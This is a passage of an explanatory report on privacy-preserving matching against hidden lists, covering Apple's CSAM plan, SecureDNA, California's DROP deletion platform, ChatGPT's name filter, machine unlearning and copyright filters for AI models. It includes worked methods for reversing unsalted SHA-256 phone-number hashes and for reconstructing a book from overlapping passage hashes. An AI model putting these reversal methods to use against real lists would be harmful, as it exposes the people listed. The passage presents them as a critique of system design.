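5. Software checks the opened pictures with a second, independent fingerprint. If it also matches, a member of staff looks at them and, if they show abuse, disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

The threshold in step 4 relies on secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them are needed to restore it. If that number is two, the key can be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each piece is another point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line. More complicated curves take more points to determine. In Apple's plan, each matching voucher supplied one point, and the curve needed more than 30.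 Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) identifies this threshold as what made the plan cryptographically new.

Hiding the match results from the device was essential. In *The Apple PSI System*, Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021) point out that a user who could see the number of matches could add a test picture and check whether the number went up. Under Apple's plan, the user would see no reaction until the account had more than 30 matches and Apple closed it.

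The threshold also protected innocent users. Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be less than one in a trillion. It assumed that its software would wrongly match one photograph in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured. If the errors are independent, a threshold of 30 meets that target even for someone with five million photographs. A burst of nearly identical pictures would probably produce the same error repeatedly, so the real risk could be higher, but a reviewer would then see that the pictures were harmless and close the case.

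These safeguards made the system less effective at protecting children. Apple would not have detected a person with 20 known abuse images, and an image that only NCMEC had listed would not have counted.

Some information would also have leaked to Apple. According to the protocol paper, Apple could see which photographs *appeared* to match even before an account passed the threshold. The device would have added fake matches so that Apple could not tell which were real, but Apple would still have learned that all the user's other photographs did not match. Apple's own review is less exact, stating that the servers learn nothing about a user's photographs until the account passes the threshold.

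### Screening DNA orders against a hidden list

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and a malicious customer could order part of a dangerous virus. Companies can check orders against a list of hazards, but a published list could show an attacker which sequences are dangerous and help them avoid detection. Customers also want to keep their orders secret, because a new sequence may be valuable.

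SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, aims to protect both. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain why ordinary hashes would fail in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. SecureDNA cuts each order into short sequences, and anyone with a fast computer could hash every possible sequence of that length and look up which one produced a given hash. A secret key prevents this, but only if neither the DNA company nor the operator of the list has it.

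SecureDNA therefore uses secret sharing to split the key among several key servers, so that no server holds all of it. With five servers and a threshold of three, for example, any three can process a request, and a thief would have to break into three before the next change of key. The DNA company blinds each sequence, as in the worked example, and sends it to the key servers. It then removes the blinding and sends the resulting hash to a database of hazards hashed with the same key. If the hash is in the database, the company refuses the order unless the customer has a permit.

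Baum and colleagues reported that their prototype could screen 10 billion DNA letters a year for about $8,000, or less than a tenth of a cent for a gene of 1,000 letters. A typical check finished faster than most web pages load. They estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years.

The developers also tested the prototype on more than 67 million DNA letters from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the sequences, and every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. Although the developers ran this test themselves, the absence of random false alarms is plausible because the system looks for exact matches. Software that matches photographs has to tolerate small changes, so it can't be expected to do as well.

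The two systems leak different things to different people.

| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| iCloud user | The approximate size of the list |
| Apple, up to 30 matches | Which photographs may match, with fake matches mixed in |
| Apple, above 30 matches | Low-resolution copies of the matching photographs |
| DNA company | Whether an order contains a listed sequence |
| Operator of the DNA database | The length of the order, which hashed entries it matched, and possibly whether it overlaps with other orders |
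| Operator of one DNA key server | How many sequences a company has checked, but not what they are |

The DNA company sees the result, so it could in principle work out the list by testing one sequence after another. To prevent this, SecureDNA limits how many sequences each company can check in a day. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how the servers confirmed who was contacting them, which weakened this limit. They rated the risk as low, and SecureDNA fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0. The flaw was outside the cryptography, so a mathematical proof of privacy does not guarantee that the finished system will keep its list secret.

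SecureDNA told the researchers that it relies mainly on monitoring for suspicious behaviour, using unpublished software. It also said that keeping the list secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues disagree. They consider secrecy an important goal and note that a much simpler system would be enough if the list could be public. Both positions are reasonable, but SecureDNA's position fits the early system better, since every entry in the 2024 prototype was a publicly known hazard.

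### A list that outsiders cannot check

Private lookup makes a list harder for outsiders to misuse, but easier for insiders. If nobody can read the entries, an operator can add a political cartoon or a photograph of a protest without anyone seeing it. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that Apple's system would have treated its entries simply as images. Apple could have listed a digital artwork and found everyone who had copied it.

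Abuse of the list is a greater worry for Apple's plan than for SecureDNA because it would have been harder to notice. A DNA customer knows when a company refuses an order, and for a public hazard SecureDNA shows which parts of the order matched. If somebody added a rival company's harmless gene to the list, the refused customers would complain. An iCloud user would have had no sign of a match, which would have stopped people from probing the list but also kept anyone outside Apple from noticing a pattern of abuse.

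Apple had anticipated this objection. An entry needed the support of organisations under two governments, so one government acting alone could not add a picture. Every device would receive the same list, so Apple could not target one person with special entries. Apple would publish a root hash, a single code computed from the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their own device. Outside auditors could confirm that Apple had built the list only from the organisations' submissions. Apple's staff would look at the pictures before reporting anybody, and Apple promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of content.

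These were serious protections, but none let an outsider see what the entries showed. Two people can use a root hash to confirm that they have the same list, but that list could still contain a protest photograph. The audit would have shown that Apple had copied the submissions faithfully, but not whether the organisations had submitted only abuse images. Two friendly governments could also have pressured one organisation each.

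Human review was the strongest protection, since a reviewer who saw a picture of a protest would know that something was wrong. But a government that could force a picture onto the list might also be able to force Apple to report the people who had it. Apple's promise to refuse was a company policy that a law could override.

### Why Apple withdrew

Apple paused the plan after strong criticism from privacy groups and abandoned it in December 2022. It explained the decision most fully in August 2023, after Sarah Gardner, who ran a child-safety campaign called the Heat Initiative, urged it to go ahead. She argued that the plan would have removed millions of abuse images from iCloud and respected survivors' privacy.

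Apple (2023) replied that it could not carry out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. It said that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other content, in other countries and in encrypted messages. It also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious material.

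Two years earlier, Apple had answered that question with its audits and its promise to refuse. The letter does not identify a flaw in the cryptography or explain why those protections were no longer enough. It seems Apple no longer believed it could keep the promise, or no longer expected users to believe it.

The letter's other arguments are weaker. It mentions parents whom other companies had wrongly accused over innocent pictures of their babies. But a new family photograph is much more likely to trigger a classifier that looks for unknown abuse than a system that matches known images, particularly one that requires 30 matches. The argument about data thieves is hard to assess because Apple does not say what a thief would have gained from vouchers nobody could open.

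Pressure for such systems continued after Apple's decision. Hawkes and colleagues noted in 2024 that British law still contained a power to require scanning of encrypted messages for child abuse content, although the government had conceded that this was not yet technically feasible.

### Making a secret list checkable

Researchers have since looked for ways to let the public check a list without reading it. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, propose three additions to systems like Apple's:

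- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and anyone can verify their certification.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list.
- Users eventually receive a notice if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures.

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the groups that sign it. They would have to examine the original pictures to know what they were approving, and few organisations may lawfully do that. A civil liberties group might be the most trusted signatory but have no legal right to see the pictures.

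Proofs of absence would help people who fear that a lawful picture has been listed. A newspaper could ask for proof that its photograph of a demonstration was not on the list, and publish the result. But the operator cannot offer proofs for every picture, because a refusal would then confirm that the picture was listed. Somebody therefore has to decide which pictures are lawful enough to ask about.

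Late notices would reveal mistakes that users currently cannot discover, but they would not expose a deliberate addition if the operator counted the match as correct.

In a different design by Thomas and colleagues at Google, the user's own device receives the result and blocks or warns about the item, and the system does not automatically report anyone. Whoever supplies an entry has to sign it, and the device receives proof that the entry is on the same list everyone else uses. A user who thinks an entry is wrong can show this evidence to anyone, including a journalist or a judge. A few privileged auditors can also examine the list and the original material behind it.

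This design makes the operator more accountable than Apple's plan would have, but it gives up some secrecy, because a user who sees the result can use it to test other items. It also relies on cryptographic hashes to prevent false matches, so it would miss a photograph that someone had only resized. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should adopt it.

Both groups of researchers accept that cryptography alone cannot settle whom to trust with the list. It can prove who approved a list, that the list has not changed and that everyone has the same copy, but not that an entry shows child abuse. Even the most private system therefore needs a custodian who holds the original.

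## Whether people can be forgotten without being kept on a list

A person who asks a company to forget them usually wants it to delete what it holds and never collect it again. These two wishes conflict. Suppose a marketing firm buys a file of names and addresses in June, and Maria, who is listed in it, asks the firm to erase her data. The firm deletes everything it holds about her, including her request. In August it buys a second file from another seller that also lists Maria, and nobody at the firm can tell that she has already objected.

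The usual remedy is a suppression list. The firm keeps Maria's email address, checks every new file against it and removes her row before using the rest. Unlike an abuse image, her email address is lawful to hold, but she has asked the firm not to keep it.

### Erasure and suppression under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, lists the grounds for erasure in *Right to erasure*. They include cases where the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or where it uses the data for direct marketing and the person objects. Read literally, the second ground would also cover the email address on the suppression list.

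According to *Right to object*, guidance from the regulator, the ICO, an objection to marketing does not automatically require erasure, and in most cases it is better to suppress the person's details, keeping "just enough information about them" to respect their wishes. The distinction is what the details are kept for. If Maria has objected, a firm breaks the law by keeping her address to send her offers. Keeping it only to recognise her is a different purpose, which the firm cannot achieve without the address.

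The right to erasure also has exceptions, such as for data that an organisation needs to comply with a legal obligation. A British advertiser cannot rely much on this exception to keep a suppression list, because data protection law does not expressly require one, according to the ASA, the country's advertising regulator. The ASA still recommends suppression lists, because an advertiser that simply deletes a person's details may contact them again after getting the same details elsewhere. When people ask GBG, a British data company, to forget them altogether, it puts them on a suppression list so that it can recognise them in data from new suppliers.

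This compromise is sensible for a shop's mailing list, but less so for an addiction clinic or a dating site, whose suppression list would show that somebody had once been a patient or a member. That person might prefer complete erasure, even with a small risk of getting an unwanted letter. The ICO's phrase "in most cases" allows for that choice, and an organisation with a sensitive list should offer it.

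### What California sends to data brokers

Data brokers gather and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly, so most people don't know which brokers to write to. California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a resident reach all the registered ones with a single request. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to process the requests since 1 August. CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations* sets out the procedure:

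1. The person proves that they live in California and enters details such as a phone number and an email address. The platform stores only a cryptographic hash of each.
2. Every broker downloads the hashed lists for the kinds of identifier it holds, at least once every 45 days.
3. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches.
4. When it finds one, it deletes everything it holds about that person, including its inferences about them. It may keep exempt data, such as public records, and anything the person gave it directly.
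5. It reports the outcome to the agency.

If an identifier matches several people, the broker keeps their data but must stop selling or sharing it.

The match has to be exact. CalPrivacy first proposed that brokers should delete a record if more than half of a person's details matched, but raised the threshold to 100% after businesses complained that they would delete the wrong people's data. A misspelled surname in a broker's file can therefore make a request based on name, date of birth and postcode fail. Another identifier may still match, so CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) encourages people to enter as many as they can.

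After deleting a person's data, the broker must keep the minimum needed to continue honouring the request. If it found no match, it must save the deletion list and check newly collected records against that list before selling them. Even a broker that has never held anything about Maria therefore has to store a code computed from her phone number. There are more than 650 registered brokers, so her request may add her to hundreds of new lists. If she later cancels it, the brokers receive another file identifying the codes she has withdrawn.

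At least one commenter objected that these lists were a security risk and asked the agency to keep the list instead. In *FSOR Appendix A*, CalPrivacy's published replies to comments, the agency answered that a broker that didn't keep the list could acquire and sell a person's data in the 45 days between downloads. It added that it could not do the checking itself because it would not have the brokers' records. The agency is right about the 45-day gap, but its second answer overlooks private lookup, which would not require it to have those records.

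### Early results

By the beginning of October 2026, more than 550,000 Californians had signed up. CalPrivacy reported that for 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted their information, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. It described these as results from the first three months, although brokers had been processing requests for only about two months by then.

Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy app's blog, cites the agency's figures for late November as over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions each. That comes to more than 120 million deletions, which saved users a lot of work because they would otherwise have had to write to each broker.

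But as Tobin points out, the brokers supply the counts. A broker that deleted one stray email address reports the same code as one that deleted a detailed profile, and "record not found" may mean that the broker holds nothing or that its spelling differs. Brokers also have a strong reason to report success, because the fine for ignoring a request is $200 per day, according to the law firm Fenwick. A broker that wrongly left 600,000 requests unprocessed could owe $120 million a day. Independent audits do not begin until 2028, and until then nobody outside the brokers can say how much of the data has been deleted.

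### Ten billion phone numbers

Anyone can reverse the hashes on the deletion lists by guessing, if there are few enough possible inputs. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) tells users that the platform never shares their raw information with brokers. The agency calls hashing "a form of encryption", which is misleading because reversing encryption takes a secret key.

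CalPrivacy's *Working with the data* publishes the whole recipe so that brokers can follow it. For a phone number, they keep the last ten digits and apply SHA-256, with no secret ingredient. Each digit has ten possible values, so there are at most

10¹⁰ = 10 billion

phone numbers. A machine that computes 10 billion hashes a second can try them all in about one second and compare the results with the list. It recovers every ten-digit number on the list, whether or not the broker had it before.

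Other identifiers are harder to guess, such as the combination of name, date of birth and postcode. Suppose there are 5,000 plausible first names, 50,000 surnames, 36,500 dates of birth and 2,000 postcodes.

| Identifier | Possible values | Time at 10 billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | At most 10 billion | 1 second |
| Name, date of birth and postcode | About 18 million billion | About three weeks |
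| Mobile advertising ID | 2¹²⁸ | About 10²¹ years |

Even the last row protects people only from an attacker who has no list of real identifiers. A broker that trades in advertising IDs can buy a file of real ones and hash them. The same is true of email addresses, which have no fixed length but appear in many marketing files.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission have warned companies for more than a decade that hashing does not make personal data anonymous. In 2012 the agency's chief technologist, Ed Felten, wrote that a computer could reverse the hash of a Social Security number in less time than it takes to fetch a coffee. In July 2024 agency staff wrote that it now takes seconds, and that companies should not treat or describe hashed data as anonymous. They cited the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According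 to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

The harm from a cracked DROP list would usually be smaller. The list shows that a Californian uses a certain number and has asked brokers to delete their data. But a dishonest broker could add the number to its own files, and the number would be reliable because the platform checks that users control the numbers they submit. The regulations forbid this use, but Schwartz, Brookman and Geoghegan (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, doubt that a ban is enough. They mention a consumer who asked a company to stop selling their data and whose details then went onto an email marketing list.

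They also feared that brokers could link one person's identifiers. The finished system reduces this risk by giving every entry its own reference number, so the hashes of a person's phone number and email address have different numbers.

CalPrivacy's assurance is literally true, since brokers receive no raw phone numbers. Its *DROP FAQ* makes the stronger claim to users that brokers learn whose records to delete "only if a match exists". That is true of brokers that follow the rules, but one that doesn't could recover the phone numbers in a second by guessing. The regulations, by contrast, refer to the hashed lists as personal information and state that anyone who submits a request consents to brokers receiving that information.

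### Salts, keys and private lookup

A common way to slow down guessing is to add a salt, a random string that is different for each entry and stored beside it. An attacker then has to repeat all 10 billion guesses for every entry. With 600,000 phone numbers on the list, that means 6 × 10¹⁵ hashes, which would take about a week at the same speed instead of a second. That delay would not deter anyone who really wanted the numbers. Salting would also make more work for honest brokers, since one with 250 million records would need to hash each of them with all 600,000 salts, which would take about four hours.

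A secret key, like the one SecureDNA uses to screen DNA orders, would stop a thief who stole only the list from guessing its entries. But brokers need to compute matching hashes from their own records. If the agency gives them the key, a dishonest broker can guess the entries as easily as before, and so can any thief who takes both the key and the list.

Private lookup avoids this by leaving both the key and the list with the agency, so a broker learns only which of its own records match. Schwartz and colleagues proposed such a system in June 2025, but accepted that brokers could not then keep identifiers for future suppression. CalPrivacy rejected the idea for that reason, replying that a method which prevents continuing suppression "fails to adequately implement the law".

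Both sides seem to have conceded too much, because a broker would not need to store the list if it ran the lookup again whenever it acquired new data, before selling any of it. The list would still exist, but in one place instead of hundreds. The agency would have to run a reliable service for hundreds of companies, and a failure could hold up lawful sales. Brokers could still test guesses by submitting invented records, so the agency would need to limit checks. A broker allowed 250 million checks every 45 days would need 40 rounds, or almost five years, to work through every phone number.

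### The names that ChatGPT would not write

A chatbot can invent false statements about a person even if no database contains them, so deleting a record may not help. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed six on his blog: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that the block affected only the consumer apps, not the interface that developers use, so the model could still produce the names. A hard-coded filter stopped its answers before they reached the user, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database.

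Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower in the case. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor. The reasons for the other blocks are less certain. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* relays a social media user's finding that several people with blocked names had filed GDPR erasure requests, which suggests a link but does not prove one.

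ChatGPT's filter was a suppression list, and anybody could check whether a name was on it by typing the name and seeing whether the chat ended. A person who had complained that ChatGPT falsely linked him to a crime now appeared in news articles that repeated the claim to explain the error.

Names are also poor identifiers. The filter affected everyone called David Mayer, and when the story broke, 404 Media could not establish which one it was meant for. A blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the conversation, so a student called David Faber could not have asked for help with a CV that had his name at the top.

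OpenAI could have revealed less about whom it was blocking by wording the refusal like the chatbot's usual reply when it has no information about a person. That works for people with little public presence. It would not have hidden the block on a well-known professor, because users would have noticed that ChatGPT gave no information about him. For someone like Hood, it would have been better to block the false claim and allow the name, though OpenAI would then have had to store a description of the claim.

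### Removing a person from a trained model

Machine unlearning is meant to change the model itself, so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a certain record. The most reliable method is to remove the record from the training data and retrain from scratch, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a large model. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, but they usually need the record to work out the adjustment.

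The simplest possible model shows why. Suppose a company stores only the average age of four customers, which is 30, and a customer aged 42 asks it to remove her. The new average is

(4 × 30 − 42) / 3 = 26.

Without the 42, the company cannot do the sum. The general version for a trained model is

θ′ ≈ θ + H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x; θ) / (n − 1),

where θ stands for the weights before the change and θ′ for the weights after it, n is the number of training records, and x is the one to remove. The term ∇ℓ(x; θ) is the gradient, which measures how the model's error on x changes with each weight, and H describes how sharply the error on the remaining records curves. In the example of the average, the gradient is 30 − 42 = −12 and H is 1, so the formula gives 30 − 12/3 = 26. A developer who has already deleted x cannot compute its gradient.

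Some newer methods don't need the rest of the training data. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, presented one that estimates H from a substitute dataset with similar statistics, then adds random noise to mask the error this introduces. A developer that no longer has its training set can use this method, but it still needs a copy of the record it wants to remove. A person asking for erasure can often supply that record, and the developer can delete it after adjusting the model.

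If nobody has the original record, a developer can prompt the model to write what it has learned about the person and train it to stop giving those answers. This training covers only the information that the prompts bring out. The developer also has no record to compare with the model's later answers, so it is hard to show that the information is gone and not just harder to extract.

Unlearning does not remove the need for a suppression list either. AI companies regularly collect new data from the web and train new models. If a page about the person is still online, the next model may learn the same facts, unless the company has kept enough information to recognise the page and leave it out.

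### Registering a face to block imitations

People who want to stop AI imitations of themselves have to hand over the likeness they want to protect. YouTube began offering likeness detection to many of its creators in October 2025. A creator who signs up provides an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then looks for the face in other people's uploads, and the creator can ask it to remove AI-generated imitations.

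To detect imitations of a person, software has to recognise their face or voice, because each imitation is a new picture or recording that won't match the fingerprint of an old one. This requires a face or voice embedding, which is much more dangerous to leak than a phone number because people can't change their faces.

The check also affects people who never registered. To find one creator's face among millions of videos, software has to analyse the other faces in them too. The operator can limit the intrusion by discarding the embeddings of those faces immediately, but users have to trust that it does. The check can also flag lookalikes, and an identical twin would match perfectly. A match shows only that a face resembles the creator's, so it does not establish that AI made the face or that the use is unlawful.

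Famous actors and politicians lose little privacy by registering, since anyone can already compute an embedding of their faces from public photographs. A private person with few pictures online loses much more, because they would be giving a company its first good sample of their face. They may reasonably wait until an imitation appears and then report that file, which a platform can block by its fingerprint without keeping any record of the face.

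## Whether a filter may keep copyrighted works to block copies of them

A record company loses very little by giving YouTube a song, because the song is already on sale, whereas a creator who gives it a sample of their face loses some privacy. However, a company may infringe copyright merely by keeping a work, or something computed from it, so that it can check videos or a chatbot's answers for copies.

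Anyone may own a copy of a novel, so whether a filter is legal depends on how the company got its copy and whether the data it keeps for comparison counts as another copy.

### Files that the owners supply

YouTube's Content ID, introduced in 2007, avoids most of the problem. A music company or film studio uploads a reference file, and YouTube checks new uploads against the file's fingerprint. When a video matches, YouTube blocks it, tells the owner how many people watch it, or shows advertisements and pays the owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance. The uploader can dispute the claim.

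An owner who supplies a file for matching has agreed to the copying that matching requires. YouTube also has the original file to consult, while StopNCII does not. The main remaining risk is that the person who supplied the file does not own the work. In 2021, US prosecutors charged two men with collecting more than $20 million in royalties by claiming songs on YouTube that were not theirs.

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, sharing platforms must make their best efforts to keep out specific unlicensed works, but only if the owners have supplied the necessary information. Platforms therefore do not have to build their own libraries of copyrighted works.

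The developer of a language model usually has no such files. Its model might repeat text from any of millions of works, and most of the copyright owners never agreed to let the developer keep a copy. Many are now hostile, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI.

### The guardrails on song lyrics

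In October 2023, Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over its chatbot Claude. They alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them, and they listed 500 songs as examples. They asked the court to make Anthropic keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and stop using unlicensed lyrics to train future models.

The publishers and Anthropic settled the request about guardrails. Their agreement, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), took effect when Judge Eumi Lee signed it on 2 January 2025. Anthropic must maintain the guardrails and apply similar ones to the text inputs and outputs of new models. It may change them if they remain about as effective. If lyrics still get through, the publishers can notify Anthropic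 in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state that it won't, and the publishers can go back to the judge.

The agreement does not describe how the guardrails work. A filter that refuses requests for the words of a named song needs only a list of titles. But the publishers alleged that Claude had answered a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with lines from "American Pie", which such a filter would miss. A filter that compares answers with real lyrics would catch those lines, but Anthropic would then need the same lyrics that the publishers wanted to keep out of its training data. The publishers could supply the lyrics for filtering alone, as they do for YouTube. The agreement does not oblige them to, although they must cooperate in good faith when Anthropic investigates a complaint.

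Both sides accepted that nothing in the agreement was an admission of wrongdoing. This contradicts Universal's description of the deal as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails*. Judge Lee later refused the order on training. In October 2025 she let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic profits when users obtain lyrics through Claude, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic therefore still has a strong reason to run a filter, whatever the filter is built from.

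### The pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection. Separately, it bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had legally bought but had no right to keep pirated ones. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) also reports this distinction. Alsup also accepted the scanning, because each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned.

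Alsup assumed, without deciding, that the trained models contained compressed copies of the books, but he still found the training lawful. He noted that Anthropic filtered Claude's answers and that the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. The filter may therefore have helped Anthropic's defence, but Alsup did not rule on what a filter may store.

The parties settled before trial, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the terms in *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees. It also stated that it had used none of the pirated files from two libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, to train its commercial models. The authors kept the right to sue over the models' output and over any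 conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from those libraries "and any copies that originate from the torrented copies", according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP Welcomes Court’s Final Settlement Approval in Bartz v. Anthropic*. One author also wanted the models deleted, but Martínez-Olguín held that this went beyond the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that objectors have since filed several appeals.

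### Filtering a book after destroying the file

Claude could still repeat a passage from one of these books, because its training data might include the same text from a purchased copy or from web pages that quote it. A filter would help prevent this, but Anthropic has to build it from something other than the files it must destroy.

It might want to compute an index from the pirated files first. Whether it could keep that index depends on whether the index counts as a "copy", which American copyright law defines as an object from which somebody can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary with a machine. A searchable text of the book plainly qualifies. A single SHA-256 hash of the whole book does not, but it would never match a chatbot's answer that quotes one page. An index detailed enough to catch a page falls between the two, and no court has ruled on one. Computing it now would also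 be risky, because the settlement does not excuse new uses of the pirated files.

Buying the books and computing an index from scans of them would be far easier to defend legally. Alsup's ruling would allow Anthropic to scan the purchased copies, but it comes from a trial court and does not bind other judges. At an assumed $20 each, one copy of every listed work would cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement.

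The owners could also supply the text. The settlement has made this easier, because its administrator sent potential owners of 99.5% of the works notices that were not returned as undeliverable, and owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. A publisher could compute the codes on its own computers and send only those, much as StopNCII's users do, so the developer would never hold the book. The settlement order doesn't require this arrangement, but it would suit both sides.

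A filter with no reference text would have to rely on indirect evidence of copying. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that in the German case described below, the model's probabilities for memorised words were often close to 100%. Software could therefore flag long runs of words to which a model gives unusually high probabilities. It would also flag the Lord's Prayer and standard software licences, and it could not identify whose work it had found.

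### Munich and London on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, two courts ruling a week apart reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of a copyrighted work. If weights can count as a copy of a song, the index a filter uses to recognize that song might too.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty withdrew its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument, holding that the model stored none of Getty's pictures and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" it had learned, according to IRIS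 Merlin, a European legal database.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The regional court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025), and that this was a reproduction regardless of exactly how the memorisation worked. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

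The Munich and London courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics, while Getty argued that it did not need to prove the model contained a copy. But the Munich court has since rejected the London reasoning more directly. On 31 July 2026 it ruled against Suno, a music generator, over six songs. Suno had argued that its weights held only learned patterns. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court instead compared the weights to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which lose some detail but are still copies.

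Neither November ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending before Munich's higher regional court. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

#### What the rulings imply for an index

None of these courts considered a filter. Munich's approach turns on whether somebody can get the work back out, and London's on whether the work is stored inside. Applying them to the things a filter might keep gives these inferences:

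| What the filter keeps | Munich's approach | London's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Full text or recording | Copy | Copy |
| Hashes of overlapping passages | Possibly a copy | Unclear |
| Hashes of separate blocks | Probably not a copy | Probably not a copy |
| Short fingerprint of a picture | Probably not a copy | Probably not a copy |
| Detailed embedding | Depends on how much an attacker can recover | Unclear |

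Overlapping passages are open to the same token-by-token guessing that recovered private keys from a simulated memorisation filter. Suppose an index holds a hash of every run of 50 tokens in a novel of 100,000 tokens. A person who has the index and the novel's first 49 tokens can try each possible next token until one matches, then move along by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the whole book takes at most

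100,000 × 50,000 = 5 billion guesses,

which a fast computer could finish in seconds. The index contains no readable words, but it would arguably fix the novel as reproducibly as ChatGPT's weights fixed the lyrics.

Hashing the novel in 2,000 separate blocks of 50 tokens largely removes this danger, because an attacker has to guess a whole block at once. The filter can still check every run of 50 tokens in an answer, so it will catch any exact copy of 99 tokens or more, which must contain at least one complete block. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for all 482,460 books in the settlement would take up about 31 gigabytes if each book were this long. The method suits novels better than songs, since a chorus may be shorter than 99 tokens.

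American courts may come to a similar test. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward, although they consider this unsatisfactory as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies, including Anthropic in *Bartz*.) If they are right, engineers can influence the legal status of an index by designing it to be hard to reverse.

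Getty's appeal could make a filter's design less important. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, so the court might consider how someone made the article instead of what it contains. The High Court rejected that approach. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that using Getty's pictures to develop the model did not make the model infringing. On the High Court's view, a company could probably import a fingerprint list into Britain even if it had made the list abroad from unlicensed copies. If Getty wins, the same list might be unlawful, however little it reveals.

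Complying with the Munich order against OpenAI may require filters that block reproductions, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. But keeping the song lyrics on a German server for such a filter might breach the order's ban on storing them there. OpenAI could use hashes instead, or ask GEMA for permission, which GEMA would have little reason to refuse. The filter would only block copies in the model's answers, though, and the court also objected to the copy in the weights.

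### Fair use and a plagiarism checker

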